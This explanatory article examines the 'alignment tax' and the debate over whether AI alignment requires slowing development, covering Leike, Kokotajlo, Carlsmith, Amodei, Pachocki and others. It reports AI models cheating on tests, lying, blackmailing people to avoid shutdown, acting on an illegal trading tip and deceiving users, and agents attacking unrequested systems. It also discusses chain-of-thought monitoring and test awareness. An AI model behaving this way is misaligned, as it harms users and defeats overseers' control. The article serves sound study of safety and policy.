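# Can AI alignment be solved without slowing development? The debate and the evidence on what safety costs

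## What an alignment tax is and what counts as slowing down

AI alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence system reliably act as its developers and users intend, including when no one is checking. Developers, researchers and governments disagree over whether they can do this for powerful systems without slowing AI development. Much of the disagreement is about the possible disadvantages of alignment. An aligned system may perform worse than an unaligned one, cost more to build or run, or arrive later. People in the field call these disadvantages the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum about AI risk, points out that the word "tax" can mislead, because the term covers developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money.

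### From pretraining to deployment

Developers build current language models in stages. In pretraining, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to make those predictions more accurate. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal but has no particular tendency to help anyone, so it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

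The developer next trains the model to behave as wanted. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Other people then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. Its scores guide further training of the first model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After testing, the developer deploys the model, usually with filters on its inputs and outputs and some monitoring of how people use it.

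Safety work can happen at any of these points. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that if one fails, the damage is limited.

The same stages also produce capability (what a system is able to do). According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability come increasingly from refinements after the initial training. This makes the tax hard to measure, because comparing a raw pretrained model with the finished product mixes the effect of alignment training with the effect of all the other training in between. A clean comparison needs a version of the model that received all of the capability training and none of the alignment training, and a developer has little commercial reason to build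 one.

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the capability to do what its user wants, or because it is misaligned and does something else despite being able to do the task. The researcher Paul Christiano distinguished alignment from capability in a 2019 talk, and a comment under his post *AI alignment landscape* notes that his scheme applies the tax only to alignment, so the ordinary expense of making a system competent does not count.

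### Three taxes on one model

The most widely used breakdown comes from Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates performance taxes (ability the model loses), development taxes (researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the calendar time needed to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release).

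Suppose a developer spends $400 million and twelve months on a model, Larch, before any alignment work. Larch then solves 80% of the problems on a programming test, at a computing cost of $1 a problem. Alignment takes another $40 million and three months, and the aligned Larch solves 76%. The development tax is 10%, the time-to-deployment tax is three months, and the performance tax is four percentage points on this test. The performance tax could be zero on another test, or negative on one where alignment training improved the model's score.

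A loss of four points on a test is hard to compare with a sum of money, so Leike proposed measuring it by how much extra computing the aligned model needs, each time it runs, to get its old score back. Suppose Larch gets back to 80% by writing two answers to a quarter of the problems and keeping the better one. It then uses 25% more computing, so the performance tax is 25%. (Leike's own example is a model that writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks. He counts this as a 40% tax, but the model would have written one of the four anyway, so the extra is 30%.) The conversion works only if something can pick out the better answer and if more computing can restore the lost ability.

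Leike had only rough figures for real models. He guessed that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. All the alignment steps together took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once the team could reuse data and code. He also thought most of the alignment development cost did not depend on the model's size. If that held for Larch, a successor costing $4 billion would still need about $40 million of alignment work, and the development tax would drop from 10% to 1%. But he added that in practice developers put bigger teams on bigger models.

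Safeguards that operate every time the model runs add a running cost, which fits most easily into Leike's computing measure. This cost need not be the same for every task. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using expensive, very safe systems only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could end in catastrophe. If Larch's developer used a system ten times as expensive for 1% of tasks and the ordinary one for the rest, the average cost per task would rise by 9%. The saving depends on the developer recognising the dangerous tasks beforehand.

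### The same costs from a competitor's side

Two years before Leike, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo drew similar distinctions while asking whether aligned systems would lose out to unaligned ones. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) calls a system performance-competitive to the extent that it can match its rivals at the relevant tasks, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it sooner than the competition, or not much later. Larch's taxes translate into these terms as follows, compared with a rival selling an identical model without the alignment work.

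| Leike's tax | Larch against its rival | Kokotajlo's term |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, left as it is | 76% of problems solved instead of 80% | Performance |
| Performance, bought back with computing | $1.25 a problem instead of $1 | Cost |
| Development | $440 million instead of $400 million | Cost |
| Time to deployment | Month 15 instead of month 12 | Date |

Leike and Kokotajlo define the tax similarly but use different baselines. Leike compares an aligned model with an unaligned version of the same model, whereas Kokotajlo compares it with the available alternatives. If Larch's developer leads the field by six months, it can spend three extra months aligning the model and still release first.

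Which form of alignment tax matters most depends on the kind of contest. Kokotajlo illustrated this with three scenarios, which he did not mean as forecasts. In the first, one AI system improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project that finishes 100 days after its rival would lose, even if its system had double the ability and cost half as much, so Larch's three-month delay could lose it the contest. In the second, AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades. A three-month delay would hardly matter, but a 25% higher running cost might decide which designs spread. In the third, powerful factions spend a decade in political manoeuvring, and the quality of each side's AI advisers matters far more than their price.

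### When a delay is a slowdown

A late release does not by itself slow AI development. Suppose Larch's developer finishes a new unaligned model every twelve months and starts the next one without waiting for alignment work to end. If alignment takes three months each time, the releases come in months 15, 27 and 39. Customers get each model three months later, but models improve as fast as before.

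Now suppose alignment gets harder with each model, taking three months for the first, six for the second and twelve for the third. Releases fall in months 15, 30 and 48, so the gap between them grows from 15 months to 18. The developer still builds more capable models on the old schedule, so it has increasingly powerful systems that it has not yet aligned. It can release them anyway, accept the growing backlog, or put off building the next one.

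In the debate that divides the field, only delaying the next model counts as slowing down. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, while a pause stops that growth for a time. Either could apply to one company or to all of them. Leike said that if alignment progress could not keep up with capabilities, people would have to slow or pause AI, which he expected to be a very difficult coordination problem.

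### From no tax to an unpayable one

LessWrong calls the two extremes "No Tax" and "Max Tax". With no tax, developers lose nothing by aligning a system, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. The explainer *What is an alignment tax?* describes the maximum tax as a case where the aligned version would take forever to develop, need infinite computing power or be completely useless. The choice is then between an unaligned system and none. According to both sources, the real tax is probably somewhere in between.

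Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, expresses this range as a number. A model's internal state at any layer is a list of *d* numbers, or a point in *d*-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space and each capability to another, and that alignment training can move the state at most a distance *B*. The tax rate τ, which runs from 0 to 1, is the squared length of the projection, or shadow, of a one-unit-long safety direction onto the space containing the capability directions. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability untouched is *B*√(1 − τ), which is all of *B* when τ is 0, 80% of it when τ is 0.36, and nothing when τ is 1.

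Young then considers how the rate changes as models grow. Under further assumptions, it is roughly τ₀ + *m*′/*d*, where *m*′ counts the capabilities that overlap with safety only because the model packs many features into limited room. Wider models have more room, so the second term shrinks as long as *m*′ grows more slowly than *d*. τ₀ reflects real connections in the data and stays constant. Young suggests testing this by plotting the tax on each task against model size to see which ones level off, but the paper is theoretical and reports no measurements. Because τ is a square, it shows how far safety and a capability overlap but not the sign. When the two directions agree, a push towards safety also improves the capability, so a high τ need not mean a large loss of capability.

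### Where the term came from

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Christiano, who described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises two responses that Christiano identified. The first is for researchers to reduce the tax, either by improving kinds of AI that are easier to align until they rival the others, or by making the existing kinds easier to align. The second is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or arranging agreements under which they all pay. Slowing down is mostly a way of paying the tax, but it can also help reduce it if researchers use the time to find less burdensome methods.

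Yudkowsky's own estimate, which the EA Forum entry dates to February 2017, measured the tax in time. He imagined two projects with the same ideas about capabilities and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can, but takes enough care to keep its chance of producing an aligned advanced AI above 25%. The other cuts every corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, so if the careless project took four years, the careful one would take at least six, and if it took ten, at least twelve. For support, he cited space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line because it had to be almost free of bugs. These examples are reasons to expect a delay, but they provide little evidence of its size, and he had no AI project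 to measure.

### Three questions about cost

Leike's three months and Yudkowsky's 50% can look like rival estimates of one quantity. They concern different systems, and arguments about the alignment tax often run together three questions:

- Do today's alignment techniques make today's models less capable?
- Would techniques good enough for much stronger systems make those systems less capable, or much more expensive?
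- Will finding those techniques take longer than building the systems that need them?

Researchers can answer the first question by experiment, and have done so for a number of models, but the answer does not settle the other two. Even if Larch had lost nothing, its developer might a few years later build a successor that writes programs too long and intricate for any person to check. RLHF depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which they could no longer do for those programs. Leike raised this point as a caveat to his own falling figures. At some stage the same techniques stop working on more capable models, so speeding up the existing routine doesn't shorten the wait for a new one. He expected developers to need AI help in judging answers, and in 2022 they were still building the tools for that.

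A replacement technique might add only 2% to the successor's running cost but take researchers ten years to discover. If the successor takes two years to build, the technique would arrive eight years after it, however small the performance tax. Conversely, researchers might already know a method that works but triples the running cost. In that case, waiting would not obviously help, and the argument would be about who pays.

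Some people talk about "solving" alignment, as though the spending will one day stop, while others talk about a tax that continues indefinitely. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) accommodates both views by treating the tax as a function of how capable the technology is. Alignment is then solved if the tax falls away once capability passes some level, and the tax is permanent if it does not.

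### What "solved" means

*What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives one of the more careful definitions of a solution. It concerns superintelligent agents, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at nearly every kind of thinking. On his account, people will have solved the problem if they build such agents, become able to draw out their main beneficial abilities safely, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and avoid a loss of control. He defines loss of control as AI systems becoming the dominant actors on the planet by seeking power in ways neither their designers nor their users intended.

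Solving the problem is only one way of not failing. People could also avoid the problem by never building such agents, or handle it by building them but using them only for safe, narrow tasks. Carlsmith also wants to keep open the option of giving up some of the benefits, or delaying them significantly, for safety. He calls that outcome "costly non-failure", which could include a long slowdown.

His definition allows a tax well above zero, as long as safety is adequately competitive, meaning that the tax is low enough, given the rivals that actually exist, that no loss of control follows. He distinguishes this from fully competitive safety, which would let a careful developer keep up with even extremely reckless ones. A method that added a year to each model could qualify if every serious competitor agreed to go slower, but it might fail in an all-out race. He acknowledges that one developer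 could meet the definition while a less careful rival was about to lose control of its own system.

### Alignment and misuse

Carlsmith leaves misuse out of his definition. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI tries to, it has done what its makers intended, so by that definition it has not gone rogue. Safeguards against misuse deal with people who want harmful help, and they are even more necessary when a model faithfully follows its user's wishes.

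Much of the evidence on what safety costs is about safeguards of this second kind, including Leike's own market example. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer and spread more widely. Leike counted the restrictions as a performance tax, though he warned that the products differed in other ways too. Suppose Larch's developer adds a filter that blocks questions about making weapons. The filter requires 5% more computing and refuses a few innocent chemistry students. Removing it would save the money spent on that computing and leave Larch as aligned as before. A monitor that reads everything Larch does is harder to classify, because it could catch both a criminal's request and sabotage by Larch itself, so its cost is partly for preventing misuse and partly for alignment.

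## The case that development need not slow

People who think alignment can keep up with the present pace of development give different reasons. Some expect customers to pay for alignment, and others expect careless companies to follow careful ones. Some researchers think the technical problem is turning out easier than they feared. Still others expect most of the protection to come from outside the model. Not all of these people oppose slowing down, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the best known, now argues for it.

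### Customers will pay for alignment

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, expects companies to align their models to win customers, because a model that reliably does what people want is a better product. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* made this argument in early 2025, soon after US Vice-President JD Vance used a summit in Paris to shift attention from AI safety to AI opportunity. It compares alignment with solar power, which cost $100 a watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30, cheap enough that people who care nothing about the climate buy it. AE Studio expects early investment to bring down any remaining overhead from alignment in the same way.

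AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* presents the same argument to American conservatives, using the F-16 as its example instead of solar panels. Military leaders thought the plane's designers were naive to insist on a light aircraft, but air forces around the world bought it because it outperformed heavier ones.

The best evidence for this argument is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most widely used alignment technique. Researchers developed it to make models less toxic and dangerous. The leading companies adopted it because it made models much better at tasks and conversation, which means its alignment tax was negative.

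AE Studio also lists ten recent papers, which are less convincing. Four of them mainly improve answers to mathematical, common-sense or planning problems, for example by having the model check its own steps. This is useful, but has little to do with whether a model behaves as intended when no one is checking. Another paper averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF so that it keeps more of its original abilities, which makes the alignment tax smaller but not negative.

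The argument depends on customers wanting the same kind of alignment that prevents disasters. Suppose Larch, the imaginary model from the previous section, ignores formatting instructions once a day and would sabotage a power station if anyone put it in charge of one. Customers will complain about the formatting but never see the sabotage, so competition gives Larch's developer a strong reason to fix only the formatting.

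AE Studio partly concedes this in a footnote, which calls such methods "highly unlikely to be sufficient for aligning superintelligent systems" and adds that more capable models may get better at evading oversight. The military version omits the footnote. AE Studio also wants governments to reward good alignment methods with grants, computing credits and contracts. One commenter asked whether officials could recognise capability work that a company had relabelled as safety. Another commenter pointed out that the arrival date of superintelligence isn't fixed. A technique that makes models more capable as well as better behaved may hasten the arrival of systems that it can't align.

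### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic on the theory that a company that builds AI carefully can reduce the risk from its competitors' models as well as its own. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry, and its good practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to match them. He calls this the "race to the top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

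Amodei gives recruiting as an example. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few people have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

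This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies that adopted them, and becoming interested in a practice is easier than paying for it. The method should also work best for practices that job applicants can see from outside. They can tell whether a company publishes risk reports, but not whether the monitoring described in those reports works.

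For the race to the top to reduce risk, a careful company must stay close enough to the front to influence the others without speeding up the whole field. Amodei acknowledges that these aims are in tension, because being ahead accelerates everyone but also gives a company the most influence, though others have some. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead to stay true to its mission, which suggests that customers did not fully compensate it for its caution.

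Investors evidently didn't regard a short delay to Anthropic's next model as a disaster. Amodei's essay included a delay of at least six weeks, but Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day the essay came out. That was 19% above the initial public offering price, although the shares had dipped below that price the week before.

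The share price shows that a company with a reputation for caution can attract a lot of money, but not that caution was the reason, since customers may simply like the models. It also doesn't show whether rivals became safer. Amodei claims that the world faces less risk than it would without Anthropic, but the company could be just as valuable if its main effect had been to make its competitors hurry.

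Amodei no longer thinks the race to the top is enough at the current speed of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He still considers a pause or a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

Critics also object to Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this without really arguing for it. The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence.

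### Finding faults and fixing them

Jan Leike, who distinguished the three alignment taxes in 2022, now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In January 2026 he published *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". A year earlier he had been nervous, because companies were training models with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at a task, and some of the results were alarming. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote an internal memo about his concerns, which he says "didn't age well".

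He changed his mind mainly because of automated auditing. Researchers give one AI model, the auditor, a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The auditor tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a third model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

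Leike's colleagues used fairly ordinary methods to stop models from doing things like blackmail. They wrote examples of good behaviour, added suitable situations to the reinforcement learning, and generated data to train the reward model. Leike says this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there.

A model might score well on an audit because it recognises the test. To check for this, Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and found training data that was making Opus 4.5 much more suspicious of tests. After the company removed the data, the model was less aware of being tested and also less misaligned. If it had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, one would expect its behaviour to get worse. Leike concludes that test awareness has some effect, but a small one compared with the overall improvement. He still calls the audits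 "very imperfect" and says he can't speak for other companies' models.

The method works only while people can see what a model has done wrong, a limit Leike pointed out in 2022. He says today's alignment work is on "easy mode". He expects that past that limit, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise hard tasks without clear right answers, and made little progress.

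Leike hopes to avoid aligning superintelligence directly by building an AI system that does alignment research as well as people do and can be trusted to take over the work. But he thinks AI has begun to speed up AI research, which might leave little time to finish. His essay is good evidence that engineering could handle the alignment problems of 2025, though he doesn't argue that the harder ones will be solved in time.

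Other researchers share much of his optimism about current models but still worry that alignment won't be solved in time. Evan Hubinger, a colleague at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) argues that aligning superintelligence may not be extremely hard, but guesses that the work is 10–20% done and not on track to finish in time. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are also better aligned, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

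### Two researchers who stopped expecting the worst

Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further than Leike and left his AI safety job in December 2025. He told Transformer (*No, alignment isn’t solved*, 2026) that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He is a little more cautious in his own essay, *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, where he says he is "fairly convinced" that models are learning to follow their developers' intentions. He expects existing tools to be enough, but wants people to keep using them and watch for trouble.

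Many people feared that heavy training on an imperfect measure of success would produce an AI with alien goals. Garriga-Alonso observes that companies have applied more and more such training, and the models have become better at doing what developers want. He says they cheat less than he would have predicted and admit it when asked.

Garriga-Alonso thinks much of the apparent dishonesty comes from models guessing what people want. In one experiment, an AI trading agent under pressure from its managers to make money received an illegal tip about a merger and bought the shares. He compares this to an employee taking a hint. The behaviour almost disappeared when the instructions strongly discouraged it, and occurred nearly every time when they encouraged it. This is encouraging, though a developer would have to think to forbid each behaviour that matters. He also cites an experiment in which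 training a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity reduced its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

The objection he takes most seriously is that models behave well only because they are too weak to seize power. He replies that they are also too weak to keep such plans out of their chain of thought, and that nobody has seen them scheming there to take over the world. This argument is reasonable for models that can't hide their plans, but much weaker for later models that can.

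Garriga-Alonso also expects developers to get many attempts. New models are expensive and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth, so he doesn't think any single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If he is right, developers can learn from failures, though they may have far fewer chances to do so if AI systems start improving their successors very quickly. In a discussion of *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy. Now what?*, one commenter argued that most of the risk comes from superintelligences arriving a few years after the first transformative systems, so the good behaviour of the early ones is misleadingly encouraging.

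David Dalrymple's change of mind was even more striking, because he had spent years on ways to contain untrustworthy AI and ran a programme for this at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. By his July interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he had left the agency and his estimate was below 5%.

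AlphaGo Zero had worried Dalrymple. The program learned the board game Go without studying any human games and beat a version that had studied them, which showed him that a machine could become extremely capable without absorbing anything from people. Language models, by contrast, learn from human writing first. He thinks this gives them a general sense of good and evil, and that later training can push them toward either one.

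His evidence is experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code also began praising Hitler. If bad traits come as a bundle, good ones probably do too, so rewarding honesty or kindness should improve a model's whole character. Rewarding it only for passing tests should make its character worse, which is how he explains o3's lying. He also makes a version of AE Studio's commercial argument, that misalignment in one area will show up in others, customers will notice, and "a misaligned product doesn't sell".

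The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, wasn't so sure. If an AI agent were negotiating for him, he wouldn't want it to admit that he had no other offers, and he expects developers to train agents in competitive situations that sometimes reward deception. If traits do come in bundles, that training could damage the rest of the agent's character. Dalrymple answered that developers shouldn't train agents this way, because agents will be productive enough to negotiate honestly. But if developers have to refuse something that customers want, the market isn't keeping models aligned by itself.

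Labenz also worried about a future model that does months of work at a time but has a one in a thousand chance of betraying its user. Dalrymple suggested having perhaps 20 AI systems work together, each with a one in a thousand chance of defecting on a given day, so that a majority would never defect at once. If the failures are independent, the daily chance of 11 or more defecting together is less than one in a billion billion. But if all 20 share a flaw and fail together, the daily chance is still one in a thousand, or about 31% over a year. Dalrymple thinks different instructions would probably make the systems varied enough, and that using models from several companies would help.

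Dalrymple is optimistic mainly because he has spent a great deal of time talking to language models and thinks they are becoming wise. Others can't easily check this evidence, which he says he "can't even transfer". In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), Gabriel Alfour objects that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people ask, and that long conversations with them can distort a person's judgement. He also says that models regularly try to deceive him. Dalrymple agrees that models often try to deceive their users, but blames this partly on hostile instructions from developers. He also thought that two Claude models released in 2026, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were steps in the wrong direction, but that Fable 5 returned to the right one.

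His estimate is also less reassuring for anyone who wants people to stay in charge, because he may count as successes some futures that they would call a loss of control. In Vals and davidad, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (2026), he says that keeping the far future under recognisably human control would be a mistake. He expects biological humans to lose power gradually and doesn't think this is necessarily bad. Even so, he calls a 5–8% risk unacceptable.

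Transformer points out that a one in 20 chance of extinction could make AI the biggest threat humanity faces. It also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in December 2025 that safe AI is possible. But he said companies would need to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors, and won't do so without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Methods for supervising stronger models have worked better than he expected, but he thinks a lot will stop working once models are far beyond human ability.

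### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think safety depends mainly on aligning models. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Laboratories can invent much faster without speeding up the other two steps. In their view, both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so how fast the methods improve is not directly relevant.

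Their historical example is electrification. Factories gained little from electric power until owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around it, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. AI adoption can look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Safety concerns slow adoption further in areas where mistakes are serious. The health software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that appeared accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was no use for detecting new cases. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators often require them to be.

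Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on many separate defences across society, an approach called resilience, than on AI companies to keep dangerous abilities under control. Suppose someone asks Larch to write a polite email telling staff to reset their passwords. The request looks the same whether it comes from an IT department or a thief, so aligning Larch better may not help. The company can still stop the thief with an email filter or a second check on password changes. Leike's essay offers some support for this approach, although it is about alignment. He says it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

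The pair have since given more weight to the possibility of rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. They still expect human and organisational change to limit how fast society transforms. They describe alignment as "only one part" of the defences they favour and want resilience to become central.

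This argument depends on powerful AI having to pass through slow human institutions before it can do great harm. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the assumption that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

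AI companies are the most worrying exception, because they can use a new model themselves without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. Leike says that people at Anthropic wrote most of their research code by hand at the start of 2025, and that Claude was writing almost all of it by January 2026. If the danger comes from a system inside the company that built it, slow adoption elsewhere provides little protection.

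The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that controlling who has powerful AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. But it acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in the alternative, resilience, which requires them to get better at ordinary policymaking. It warns that if they don't, they may be forced into more drastic measures that cost more and work less well.

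## The case for slowing or stopping

Several of the people asking for slower AI development run AI companies. They still want to build more powerful systems, but at a rate that lets safety work keep up. Others want companies to stop, because they doubt that safety methods tested on today's systems will work on much more powerful ones.

### What changed Amodei's mind

Dario Amodei gave two reasons in September 2026 for wanting to slow AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation. Amodei thinks that, if left unchecked, this process could move too fast for people to understand and control the results. His second reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6–12 months an equally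 misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners were calling for one, because it wasn't clear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment, he says, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can do both, and he considers them an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong. If slowing down delayed critical levels of capability by even a year or two, he believes companies could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong by spending that time on alignment.

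His September plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. These embedded evaluators check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Similarly, banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this first step without waiting for its rivals, and has since begun working with evaluators.

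In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some such agreements are legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Both later steps depend on the first, since a company is unlikely to hold back for long if it can't check that its competitors are doing the same.

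### The waiting period

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for US legislation. It would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh summarises its five principles:

- Companies must assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outside testers must test the models, with the power to block internal training as well as release.
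- Outside evaluators must have employee-like access to the companies.
- Companies must wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei accepts some uses of AI in AI research, such as writing code to filter data, which companies have had models do for years. A waiting period lets this continue but stops a new model from immediately working on its replacement. He suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a government agency lengthen the period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During those days, it can use the new model for safety and security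 work but not for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Writing a rule that delays internal deployment for safety testing takes some care, because a model in training changes constantly. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests applying the rule to checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves during training. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a checkpoint, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems take longer to find in more capable models. Training could continue during the wait, because stopping it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

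### Why OpenAI's chief scientist wants to slow down

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reached a similar conclusion in *An Alien Mind* (2026), six days before Amodei's first essay. His main concern is whether a model's values will hold in situations its training didn't include. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do the task it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it sticks to broad principles when its instructions are unclear or its surroundings are unfamiliar or hostile.

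Pachocki finds a weakness in each of the two main ways developers train models to have good values. One is to reward a model for following written principles, which works well on average but depends on training the model in the right situations. The OpenAI agents in the incident that alarmed Amodei followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of their training in other ways.

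Developers can also build on the good character that a model absorbs from human writing. David Dalrymple similarly hopes that good traits come as a bundle. Pachocki objects that a model under enough pressure to achieve very hard goals can learn to adjust its good-sounding thoughts to fit those goals. He says researchers have probably already seen this in another company's model.

Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but warns that alignment may not improve enough to stay ahead of general intelligence. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's values carry over to new situations, so developers have to watch what their models do. OpenAI mainly does this by reading the model's chain of thought, and its own evaluations show that the method is becoming less reliable.

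He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until every developer has to meet the same safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He thinks the best argument for speed is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems from other AI, but he says this can't excuse recklessness.

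Pachocki's argument for slowing down is in tension with OpenAI's effort to build an automated AI researcher. The Chinese commentary *We Must Not Be Frightened by Silicon Valley's "AI Brake" Theory* (Huxiu, 2026) objects that he wants to use an AI he doesn't understand to solve the problem of not understanding AI. It adds that if a company argues both that it must be fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first will happen. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, notes that on the day the essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, points to Pachocki's admission that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but prioritizes automating AI research.

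Pachocki answers that OpenAI pursues automated research because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and that greatly accelerating the field isn't the right choice for researchers as a whole. He can consistently want a rule for everyone while declining to follow it alone. He says OpenAI will hold back by itself when necessary, but much of the slowdown he wants depends on a rule that doesn't exist yet.

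### A limit on superintelligence

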